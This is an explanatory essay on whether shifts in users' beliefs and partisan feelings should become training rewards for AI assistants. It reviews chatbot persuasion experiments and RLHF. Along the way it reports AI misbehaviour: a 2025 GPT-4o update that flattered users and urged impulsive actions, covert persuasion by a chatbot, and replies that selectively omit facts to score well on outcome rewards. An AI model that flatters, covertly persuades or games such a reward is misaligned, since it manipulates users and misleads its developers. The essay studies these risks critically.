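# Changing Users' Attitudes as a Training Target for the Civic Effects of AI Assistants

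## Attitude experiments and how AI assistants are trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational programs that run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. In recent years social scientists have run many randomized experiments in which participants talk with an assistant for a few minutes and answer the same survey questions before and after. These conversations have lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, changed their opinions on policy and warmed their feelings toward supporters of the opposing party. Some researchers think they might help remedy political division. AI developers shape their models largely by choosing a number, called a training target, and training the model to increase it. The attitude changes measured in these experiments could serve as training targets, but whether they ever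 should is an open question.

### Measuring a change of attitude

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. EGAP's methods guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* defines these as experiments run inside a survey, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different conditions and attribute differences between the groups' answers to those conditions and some random noise.

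Researchers usually measure opinions with an agreement scale. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked Americans whether the country should admit fewer immigrants each year, on a seven-point scale from 1 ("agree completely") through 4 ("in between") to 7 ("disagree completely"). Researchers usually measure feelings with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate how warmly they regard a group from 0 to 100. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, calculate affective polarization by subtracting a participant's rating of the opposing party from the rating of their own. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 scores 55. The average score in that study was 47.5 before any conversation.

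"Polarization" also has other meanings. Issue polarization is how far people's policy opinions lie from one another or from the middle of a scale. Perceived polarization is how far apart people believe the parties' opinions are. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some conversations lowered affective and perceived polarization without changing participants' own policy positions. Thermometer ratings also differ between studies, since Walter asked participants to rate a person with a very different opinion on the issue, while Kim and colleagues asked them to rate a party.

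A difference between someone's answers before and after a conversation is not yet an effect of the conversation. People also shift because they have had ten minutes to think, or because a second reading of the question strikes them differently. Researchers therefore want to know what the same person would have answered without the treatment. Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, set this out in the standard notation. Let Y_i(1) be the answer that participant i would give after the conversation under study, and Y_i(0) the answer the same participant would give after the control condition. The average treatment effect is

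$$\Delta = E[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,]$$

where E stands for the average over the population. Nobody ever observes both answers for one person, so the individual differences inside the brackets stay hidden. Their average is still within reach, because random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance, and the researcher can compare group means:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

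If Y is the change from the first survey to the second, the formula gives attitude change, which from here on means the shift in what people report beyond the shift in a control group. Researchers also commonly compare the later answers alone, as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did with nearly 77,000 British participants. Random assignment makes the groups' starting points equal on average, so both calculations estimate the same thing. The first survey is still useful because it shows which way each person would have to move and lets analysts remove some of the noise.

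In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had one group of Democrats talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Afterwards this group rated Republicans at 29.2 degrees on average, compared with 17.0 for a control group that had talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs. The estimated effect is 12.2 degrees. Individual ratings had a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 21 degrees, so researchers would also report the effect as 0.58 standard deviations. Standard deviations allow comparison across scales but give little sense of how large the effect is.

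The choice of control matters because an experiment measures an effect as a difference from the control group. Lira Luttges and colleagues had another group of Democrats play the video game Space Invaders, and those participants rated Republicans at 17.1 degrees, almost the same as the cats-and-dogs group. The pleasure of chatting with a machine is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Walter's first experiment, on American support for Ukraine, is harder to interpret. Walter instructed one chatbot to bring participants to the middle of the scale, and the control chatbot to make them feel validated and more confident in the stance they already held. Walter reports that the first chatbot cut issue polarization by about 20 percentage points relative to the control. If the control chatbot hardened anyone's opinion, the comparison counts that hardening as moderation by the other chatbot.

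Participants who guess that a study is about reducing hostility may report warmth they do not feel in order to please the experimenter. This is called an experimenter demand effect, and it is probably a smaller problem than it sounds. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which reports tests on more than 12,000 participants, likewise argues that online survey experiments are fairly robust. As a precaution, Kim and colleagues gave every group a political conversation with a chatbot, so that no group had an obviously special task. They still treat their immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change.

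A delayed follow-up can test both whether people answered out of politeness and whether the effect faded as they forgot. Walter contacted the same people about a month later, using a different researcher account, a new page design and filler questions to make the survey look unrelated. About 70 percent took part, and the effect on opinions about Ukraine was still statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate shift in policy opinion remained after a month. Feelings of warmth have faded more. In the final study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, an immediate effect of 0.46 standard deviations shrank to 0.05 after a week, too small to distinguish from zero. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, nearly every effect had disappeared after four weeks or more. These studies differ in topic, model and control, so the contrast between opinions and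 feelings is only suggestive.

Survey experiments are also limited because they measure only what a conversation does once it takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some participants, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument. Immigration, a far more prominent issue, came up in 0.3 percent of conversations on the platform.

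### How an assistant gets its behavior

The easiest way to change an assistant's behavior is with a system prompt, instructions that the developer or experimenter sends to the model before the conversation begins and that the user does not see. Walter's moderating chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a system prompt that set the goal and supplied fact-checked arguments. A system prompt does not change the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so the behavior lasts only while the prompt is in use.

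Training changes a model's parameters. In the first phase, the model practices predicting the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, which leaves it a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage that was shown the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. Developers first correct this by fine-tuning the model on examples. They collect good replies to many requests and adjust the parameters to make similar replies more likely.

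Examples are less help where quality is easier to recognize than to write down. There developers collect comparisons, in which people see several replies to one request and pick the better one. From these they train a reward model, a separate model that takes a request and a reply and returns a single score. Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The assistant produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. In simplified notation, the objective that Lambert gives is

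$$\max_{\pi}\; E[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the request, y the reply, r the reward and π the model in training. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's replies diverge from those of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets the penalty's weight. Developers need the penalty because the reward is, in Lambert's phrase, "at best a proxy objective", and a model trained too hard on a proxy ends up with high scores and bad replies.

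Mathematically, r can come from any source. It can be a prediction of which reply people would prefer, or a check on whether the answer to a math problem is correct. It could also be a user's answer, on a seven-point scale, to a question about immigration.

### Reporting, monitoring and optimizing

A measured shift in attitudes can be used in three different ways. Researchers can report it, as in the experiments above. A developer can monitor it as a side effect, for instance by repeating the thermometer experiment on every new version and holding back any version that leaves users more hostile to the other party. A developer can also optimize for it by including it in the reward, so that training favors replies that increase it.

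OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which a measure used for monitoring also became a training target. The company had been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, to compare model versions in small tests before launch. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the same kind of ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The case is not a clean experiment because the update combined several changes, which OpenAI thinks together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Still, the tests before launch had looked good, and they relied in part on the kind of ratings the model had just been trained to raise. A good score on a measure is much weaker evidence that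 a model is working well once that measure is part of the reward.

The boundary between monitoring a measure and optimizing it is somewhat blurry, because a developer who repeatedly releases whichever version does best on a monitored measure is slowly optimizing it. But choosing among a handful of versions exerts far less pressure than reinforcement learning over a very large number of replies.

In the best-known civic experiments, Walter, Kim and colleagues, and Lira Luttges and colleagues all steered an existing model with a prompt rather than training it. The main exception is Hackenburg and colleagues, who also trained a reward model to predict belief change. Prompt experiments show that a model can shift attitudes. They leave open what would happen if training rewarded such shifts, because a prompt calls for a style of argument its author had in mind, whereas training favors any style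 that scores well, including ones nobody would have approved.

Most of the experiments also used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones. Velez and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, are an exception. The choice of model can affect the results considerably. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, and found the newer one 3.5 percentage points more persuasive.

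### The question and a running example

Suppose a developer can estimate Δ, the average effect of an assistant's conversations on users' belief in a false claim, their warmth toward the opposing party, or how far their policy opinions are from the middle of a scale. Should the developer make the reward r increase with Δ? If it did, could training raise Δ without producing an assistant that deliberately persuades people, or one that manipulates them by bypassing or subverting their reasoning?

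A user might tell an assistant that the country lets in too many immigrants and ask whether it should admit fewer. On Walter's scale, this user would choose 2, "agree strongly". The user also believes that three times as many immigrants arrive each year as really do, and rates the opposing party at 20 degrees on the thermometer. After the conversation, the user might have the right figure, rate the other party at 30 degrees, or answer 4 instead of 2. A reward computed from any of these later answers is an outcome reward. A conduct reward depends only on what the assistant says and how it says it.

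An outcome reward and a conduct reward can favor different replies to the same user. A complete reply might correct the arrival figure and set out the best arguments for and against lower immigration, after which the user still answers 2. A selective reply might leave out every fact that favors restriction, after which the user answers 4. An outcome reward for moving toward the middle would score the selective reply higher, while a conduct reward for accuracy and balance would score the complete one higher.

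## Correcting false beliefs as a target

The user in the running example thinks three times as many immigrants arrive each year as really do. Official arrival figures can settle that question, but no comparable record can settle how warmly the user should regard the opposing party or how many immigrants the country should admit. False beliefs are therefore the natural place to start when choosing which attitude changes to reward. The target is to move a user's belief toward what the evidence supports. The assistant's success depends on whether it brings the user closer to the true figure or moves them further away, even if the user feels better informed in both cases.

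### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, along with their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each answer into one sentence. Participants then rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), and the researchers kept only participants who gave at least 50.

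About 60 percent of these believers, chosen at random, discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The system prompt included the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The others talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone knew they were talking with an AI. The conversations lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

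In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief in the treated groups fell by 21 and 19 percent from its starting level, which is where the often-quoted figure of about 20 percent comes from. In the first experiment, 27 percent of treated participants ended up below 50, compared with 2 percent of controls. Most believers became less sure of their theory but did not abandon it.

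Costello and colleagues contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound in belief. Nearly a third of the sample had dropped out by the second follow-up. The conversations also weakened belief in theories they hadn't covered. The researchers had asked participants beforehand about 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Among those that a participant had believed, average belief fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group. After two months, a gap of 5.3 points remained.

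Treated participants in the second experiment also became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their old theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Being more willing to ignore other citizens is a questionable civic improvement, even if those citizens are wrong.

### The 2026 correction

In mid-2026 *Science*, which had published the paper behind these numbers, issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while a journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis code did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The authors had looked into the inconsistencies and reported them to the journal, saying that the corrected results matched the originals in direction,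 statistical significance and substantive size.

In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the paper's public data archive. The files cover 748 screened participants from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second, a total of 2,094, compared with the 2,190 reported in the paper. Of these 2,094, 2,044 rated their belief before and after the conversation. The main claims are unchanged in the archive's summary. Belief fell by about 20 percent, the drop was still present after two months, and belief in unrelated theories also fell somewhat.

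*Science* does not appear to have formally corrected the article itself. Until it does, the rounded 20 percent and the new sample sizes are the safest figures to quote. The more precise estimates above, including those for spillover, come from the uncorrected analysis.

Other datasets also support the basic finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Several later trials, most by overlapping teams, have also found that such conversations lower belief.

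### Why the conversations work

If belief fell because the chatbot was charming or seemed authoritative, a reward for lowering belief would be a reward for charm and authority. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first study assigned 1,290 believers (1,297 in an earlier version of the paper) to eight groups. One group received the 2024 treatment. For two others, the researchers changed only how they measured belief. In the remaining five they changed the conversation:

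- They told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds.
- They presented the conversation as a debate.
- They told the model to be brief, which roughly halved the length of its replies.
- They told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them.
- They told the model to persuade people without using evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it still said the theory was false.

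Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. An earlier abstract of *Just the facts* described the result in that condition as null, while the current version more cautiously reports a substantial reduction. When asked why they felt persuaded, people overwhelmingly cited the AI's evidence.

The other changes may still have weakened the effect. The researchers planned their sample to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth or a quarter. Their second study, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, found that a single tailored message could be as effective as a whole dialogue.

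The most encouraging result for training is that a model told to inform people did roughly as well as one told to persuade them. Announcing the persuasive aim also did no obvious damage. A developer who wants users to hold fewer false beliefs may therefore not need a model that tries to persuade them, and especially not one that hides that aim.

The effect probably has more to do with a model's ability to answer whatever a particular believer brings up than with deference to a machine. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, belief fell even when participants thought the AI was human. Believers' reasons also vary widely, as Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In their data on the "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges a plot to replace white Christians,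 60 percent of the supporting claims came from just one participant each, so a standard leaflet would miss most of those claims.

### How far the effect reaches

Rabb and colleagues tested whether evidence could shift beliefs tied to prejudice. They recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory and had some of them discuss it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belief fell by 13.1 points relative to a control conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points relative to a bare statement that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The second comparison is useful because participants eager to please the researchers would also have backed down after the bare statement.

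About five weeks later, average belief in the treated group had risen from 67.4 to 70.3, still well below its starting level of 82.3. But belief in the control group had fallen, and the researchers estimate that only about half of the original effect was left. This is reason for some caution about the 2024 claim that the effect lasted two months virtually undiminished, since that claim relied mainly on comparing treated participants with their own earlier ratings.

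The trial also measured how favorably participants saw Jews, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the whole sample, the conversation made no detectable difference. Among the 266 people who had started below 50, it raised favorability by 7.3 points, although a direct comparison of the groups at the follow-up no longer showed a significant effect. Correcting a hostile belief can therefore reduce hostility in the most hostile people, but a developer could not assume that it will.

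The method can also work when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 believers) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 believers). Conversations with Google's Gemini models lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points relative to an unrelated chat, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points relative to a list of 15 sourced facts. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution about what was still unknown.

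Evidence is mixed on whether this caution carried over to later events. Two months after the first study, treated participants were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the Kirk study, a similar test about an attack on a Michigan church found no effect.

Belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election has proved harder to change. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such claims. According to the supplementary materials, a fact-based conversation lowered confidence in the participant's own fraud claim by 4.4 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. Belief that fraud had changed the result fell by 3.6 points. Neither affective polarization nor expectations of a fair count in 2024 changed detectably.

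One group in the first experiment talked with a model that was instructed to use a summary of their values without telling them. This did no better than plain information, which is another sign that concealment helps little.

The 2024 experiments had found a fall of 10.6 points on the same topic in the uncorrected data, so the effect seems to depend heavily on who takes part and how researchers ask the question. A University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, found little or no change and also reports problems with unsupported claims by the model. By contrast, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports the increase described in its title. The average effect is probably modest for politically charged beliefs and larger for beliefs that matter less to people's party loyalties.

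### Who decides what is true

The main strength of this target is that its standard is independent of the developer's preferences and the user's feelings. If a user's belief in a baseless claim falls from 80 to 60, the developer can use the evidence to explain to a supporter of any party why that is an improvement. The same standard can be used to identify harm. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that chatbots told to promote conspiracy theories can raise belief in them. A reward for accuracy would treat that result as a failure, even though a reward for persuasion would treat it as a success.

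But someone has to decide which beliefs are false. In the 2024 experiments, one GPT-4 model classified a participant's statement as a conspiracy theory and another argued that it was false. This was tolerable for research, partly because people could check the results. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker, who examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. In training, the same arrangement would repeatedly grade users' beliefs against a model's own judgments, and no one would check most of the results.

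The Kirk study shows how rewarding a model for correcting false beliefs could go wrong. In 34 conversations, the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. If the answer key had come from the same model, it would have earned a reward when a user came to agree.

A developer could reduce this danger by limiting the key to questions with a public record, noting the source and date of each answer, and letting outsiders challenge the answers. Such a key could include the number of immigrants who arrived last year, but it would exclude most of what people argue about. A stricter key covers fewer of users' beliefs, and even an entirely correct one can be politically lopsided, because false beliefs are not evenly spread across the parties.

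Some conspiracy theories are true, and a few participants in 2024 named one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. The model was instructed to argue against these too. Belief in them did not fall, and the difference from the other theories was statistically significant. This is reassuring, but only 1.2 percent of participants in the second experiment named a true theory, probably fewer than twenty people. The margin of error on their average change ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

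The first experiment separately tested whether the conversations made people better at telling three true conspiracy theories from the false ones. The result was in the direction of improvement but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The spillover to other theories may still have been partly a general loss of belief in conspiracy theories, true or false.

When a story is still breaking, the developer may not know which kind of case it is. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that an unfolding event might turn out to be a real conspiracy. The answer key would therefore have to contain probabilities that the developer revises as evidence comes in. A claim with thin support might get 10 percent today and 95 percent after an investigation. An assistant that had lowered a user's confidence in the claim from 90 to 10 percent in the meantime would have done its job on the evidence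 available, though the user might understandably disagree.

When experts disagree, a single probability is more precise than anyone's knowledge. Suppose informed economists put the chance that immigration lowers wages in some occupation anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The developer could use that range as the answer key, rewarding the assistant for lowering a user's estimate from 95 to 70 percent but not for lowering it further to 40. If the range is very wide, it makes sense to leave the question out. The key should not include whether the country *should* admit fewer immigrants, because two people can agree on every fact and still answer differently.

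### Rewarding calibration

An assistant can also lower a belief further than the evidence warrants. This was seldom a danger for the theories in these experiments, because the average believer remained too confident even after the conversation. It would be a danger for claims that are only doubtful, and a reward for lowering belief would still encourage the assistant to lower it further.

A better target is calibration, meaning confidence that matches the evidence. Strictly speaking, calibration describes a whole set of judgments: someone is calibrated if about 70 percent of the things they are 70 percent sure of are true. For one belief, a reward can compare the user's error before and after the conversation:

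$$r = (b_0 - q)^2 - (b_1 - q)^2$$

Here b₀ is the user's confidence before the conversation, b₁ is their confidence afterwards, and q is the confidence that the evidence supports, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is positive if the user ends up closer to q and negative if they end up further away. Squaring makes large errors count for more.

The table compares this reward with a simple reward for lowering belief. The numbers are invented, and the user's belief starts at 80 percent each time.

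| Claim | Confidence the evidence supports | User's confidence afterwards | Reward for lowering belief (points) | Calibration reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost certainly false | 2% | 60% | 20 | 0.27 |
| Doubtful | 40% | 45% | 35 | 0.16 |
| Doubtful | 40% | 0% | 80 | 0.00 |
| Almost certainly true | 98% | 60% | 20 | −0.11 |

The simple reward is highest when the assistant talks the user out of a doubtful claim entirely. The calibration reward in that case is zero, because the user has gone from 40 points overconfident to 40 points underconfident. The simple reward also gives the same 20 points for undermining a true claim as for undermining a false one.

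If a claim is eventually settled, the developer can use the actual outcome y, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Forecasters call the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome the Brier score. If q is the true probability, a user with confidence b has an expected score of

$$E[(b-y)^2] = (b-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the user, so users get the lowest (best) average score by matching the evidence. The developer can score its own answer key the same way to check whether its probabilities were accurate.

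Rewarding calibration will do little to protect true beliefs if they are rare in the training data. Suppose a user believes ten claims at 80 percent each, and only one is true. An indiscriminate assistant lowers all ten to 60, while a discerning one lowers the nine false claims to 60 and raises the true one to 90. With false claims scored at 0 and true ones at 1, the indiscriminate assistant gets a total calibration reward of 2.40 and the discerning one gets 2.55. The gap of 0.15 is a small incentive to learn to tell true claims from false ones. With five true claims and five false ones, the totals are 0.80 and 1.55, a gap of 0.75.

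A developer should therefore include many true claims, some of which users wrongly doubt. The 2024 experiments analyzed only people who rated their belief in their theory at 50 or higher, and the model always tried to lower that rating. The results cannot show how well the same method would increase belief in a true claim.

Even with a perfect answer key, people could reach the right belief for a bad reason. A user might accept the correct immigration figure because the assistant showed them the official count, because it sounded sure of itself, or because it left out an awkward fact about how officials compile the count. The calibration reward would be the same in all three cases. In the 2024 experiments, people with more trust in generative AI changed their minds more. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Penn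 State researchers found people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when it is badly wrong.

*Just the Facts* is the best reply to the worry that a model rewarded for correcting false beliefs might persuade people by means other than evidence. The models it tested reduced false beliefs much less when they had no evidence to offer. But those models were following prompts, and a model trained on the reward might rely less on evidence if another method earned a higher reward.

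To tell whether a user weighed the evidence or deferred to a confident voice, a developer could ask more than one question after the conversation. The developer could ask the user to explain the figure, or show them a weak argument against it and then a strong one. The developer could also have the assistant argue against something true in a test group that had consented. Users who weighed the evidence should hold on to the true belief more than the false one, while users who deferred would probably give up both.

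## Reducing hostility between partisans as a target

A user can get every immigration figure right and still rate the opposing party at 20 degrees on a feeling thermometer. Nothing can show that rating to be mistaken, so the case for rewarding an assistant for producing warmer feelings depends on what they lead to, and on whether a conversation can make them last long enough to matter.

### Three kinds of polarization

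As a formula, affective polarization is

$$A = W_{\text{own}} - W_{\text{other}}$$

where W_own and W_other are a person's thermometer ratings of their own party and the opposing one. If the user in the running example gives their own party 80, A is 60. It would fall by 10 if the user warmed to the other party by 10 degrees, and by the same amount if they cooled toward their own.

To measure perceived polarization, Kim and colleagues asked participants to guess, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much Democrats and Republicans would each agree with a policy statement, and took the distance between the two guesses. For issue polarization, they compared the participant's own answer with the midpoint of 50.

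These three quantities don't always vary together. Someone may want far less immigration, know roughly what the other party wants, and like the people who want it. But the quantities are connected. *Beyond observational relationships*, which reports an experiment in ten countries, concludes that policy disputes cause affective polarization.

### Chatbots that break partisan expectations

Kim and colleagues suspected that political conversations have little effect when they go as expected, because a Democrat who hears a Republican disagree learns nothing new about Republicans. In September 2025 they asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick an issue they cared about and write down their position. Each participant then discussed the issue with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of either the participant's own party or the opposing one, and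 it either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The baseline was a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them, because most political talk is of that kind.

| Chatbot's role | Change in affective polarization | Main source of the change | Change in satisfaction (five-point scale) |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Co-partisan who disagrees | −3.12 | Own party 2.28 points cooler | −0.80 |
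| Opponent who agrees | −5.29 | Other party 4.27 points warmer | −0.28 |
| Opponent who disagrees | −3.02 | Other party 2.28 points warmer | −0.71 |

The result for the disagreeing opponent is fragile. It disappeared when the researchers kept only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and they suspect that it partly reflects their instruction to stay civil. The disagreeing co-partisan narrowed the gap mostly by making people like their own side less. That may or may not be an improvement, since these people may have become more independent-minded or just more alienated from politics.

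All of these effects are measured against a chatbot that agreed with participants in the name of their own party. As in Walter's first experiment, if that baseline chatbot made any participants more hostile, the increase would appear in the results as a reduction by the other chatbots.

Perceived polarization also fell, by 4.62 points with the disagreeing co-partisan and 9.64 with the agreeing opponent. Participants' own policy opinions did not detectably change, which will appeal to a developer who wants to reduce hostility without influencing anyone's politics. But the larger drop occurred because participants placed the other party 11.30 points closer to themselves, and the researchers did not measure whether these new placements were more accurate. Some participants may have corrected an overestimate of the distance, while others may have come to underestimate it. A chatbot that plays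 an opponent who agrees with whatever the user thinks would give a user with a fringe opinion the impression that the other party shares it.

Nearly all of these effects had faded by the follow-up at least four weeks later. The only one still statistically significant was that people who had met the disagreeing co-partisan saw their party as further from their own position.

Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, and most willing to talk with it again. The two chatbots that broke expectations also left people with less trust in AI. A developer who trains on users' approval would therefore push the assistant toward partisan agreement, and a reward for lower hostility would have to counteract that. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot as a tool for isolating a cause, not as a remedy to deploy.

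### Hearing the other side from a machine

Lira Luttges and colleagues had a chatbot play a typical member of the opposing party, rather than an unusual one who agrees with the user. Participants tried to learn what typical members think. This approach, which the researchers call synthetic contact, adapts a long line of research in which contact between members of different groups reduced prejudice.

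Few partisans want such contact with a human. In the first of their five studies, which had 3,960 participants in total, the researchers offered people a choice between talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes and contemplating their own death for some amount of time. They varied that time until each person was indifferent between the two. It averaged 9.65 minutes when the opponent was human and 5.06 minutes when the opponent was an AI.

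In the second study, Democrats and Republicans rated their own attitudes to green consumption on a five-point scale and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican was mildly in favor. After ten minutes with the chatbot, guesses across both parties were 0.39 points more accurate and ratings of the other party were 4.3 degrees warmer. People whose guesses became more accurate also tended to warm more to the other party. The study had no control group, so the evidence for its gains in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the warmth effects in the randomized studies.

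The chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented. Real Republicans averaged 3.73 on the scale, while the Republican chatbot scored 3.08. The chatbot still helped, because most Democrats had started with an even less accurate picture of Republicans. A user whose picture was already accurate could have ended up with a worse one.

Synthetic contact also changed what people did. After five minutes with an AI opponent, 67 percent of participants chose a real conversation with a member of the other party over three minutes of contemplating death, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed cats and dogs. Participants then had to do what they had chosen. A modest increase in willingness to meet actual opponents may matter more than a few degrees on a feeling thermometer, because those meetings can improve relations in ways that a fading feeling cannot. When the researchers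 pooled the one-week follow-ups from two of their studies, the extra warmth had faded to about 0.12 standard deviations.

An assistant may not need to play a partisan. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans argue about a political issue with a chatbot that took the opposite position, while another 58 wrote an essay alone. Some participants defended their own view, while others had to argue against it, so the chatbot defended what they believed. Research on classroom debates suggested that arguing against their own view would soften people more than defending it.

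Instead, hostility fell by 0.21 standard deviations more among participants who argued for their own view than among those who played devil's advocate. The measure compared how participants judged people who agreed and disagreed with them on the issue, so it is related to the thermometer gap but not identical to it. Those who argued for their own view probably became less hostile because they had to listen to the other side's case, whereas the devil's advocates heard a machine argue eloquently for their own opinion.

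Unlike the participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who defended their own view also changed their position on the issue. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this change could account for about 15 percent of the extra drop in hostility. So a conversation can reduce hostility partly by persuading people, and a developer can't assume that it will do one without the other. The chatbot's manner may matter as well as the content of its arguments. In an experiment on aid to Ukraine that the Social Science Research Council summarizes, people felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them when the chatbot argued back but also accepted other views and asked questions.

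Zhu and colleagues brought 350 participants back two weeks later for a second conversation. Those who had defended their own view showed no sign of the earlier drop when it began, but this conversation was about a different issue, and the questions were about people on either side of that issue. In an exploratory analysis, the devil's advocates had become slightly better at taking other people's perspectives since the first conversation. This could be a real delayed benefit, but a larger sample is needed to confirm it.

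### Does lower hostility protect democracy?

There is only weak American evidence that partisan hostility makes voters tolerate cheating, violence or the abuse of power by their own side. Many people worry about hostility because they think it has this effect. If it does, an assistant that reduced hostility would benefit democracy.

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested directly whether hostility toward the other party affects people's political choices. Across five experiments with 12,341 participants, they shifted people's feelings about the other party by the equivalent of reversing about three decades of rising hostility. They found no evidence that this affected many political outcomes. It changed only answers to general questions about personal relations with the other side.

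The largest test, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024), compared the treatments on 32,059 Americans. The team chose the 25 from 252 proposals by researchers and practitioners. Most of the treatments were short videos, texts or exercises. Twenty-three reduced animosity toward the other party, by as much as 10.5 points, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points. The treatments also changed behavior, raising the average amount participants gave when dividing 50 cents with a stranger from the other party from 17.6 cents to 19.8 cents.

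Only six of the 25 treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and only five reduced support for partisan violence. Voelkel and colleagues then tested whether the treatments that reduced animosity most also improved democratic attitudes most. The correlation between effects on animosity and effects on support for undemocratic practices was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was about half of what academics and practitioners had predicted. For support for partisan violence, the correlation was −0.02.

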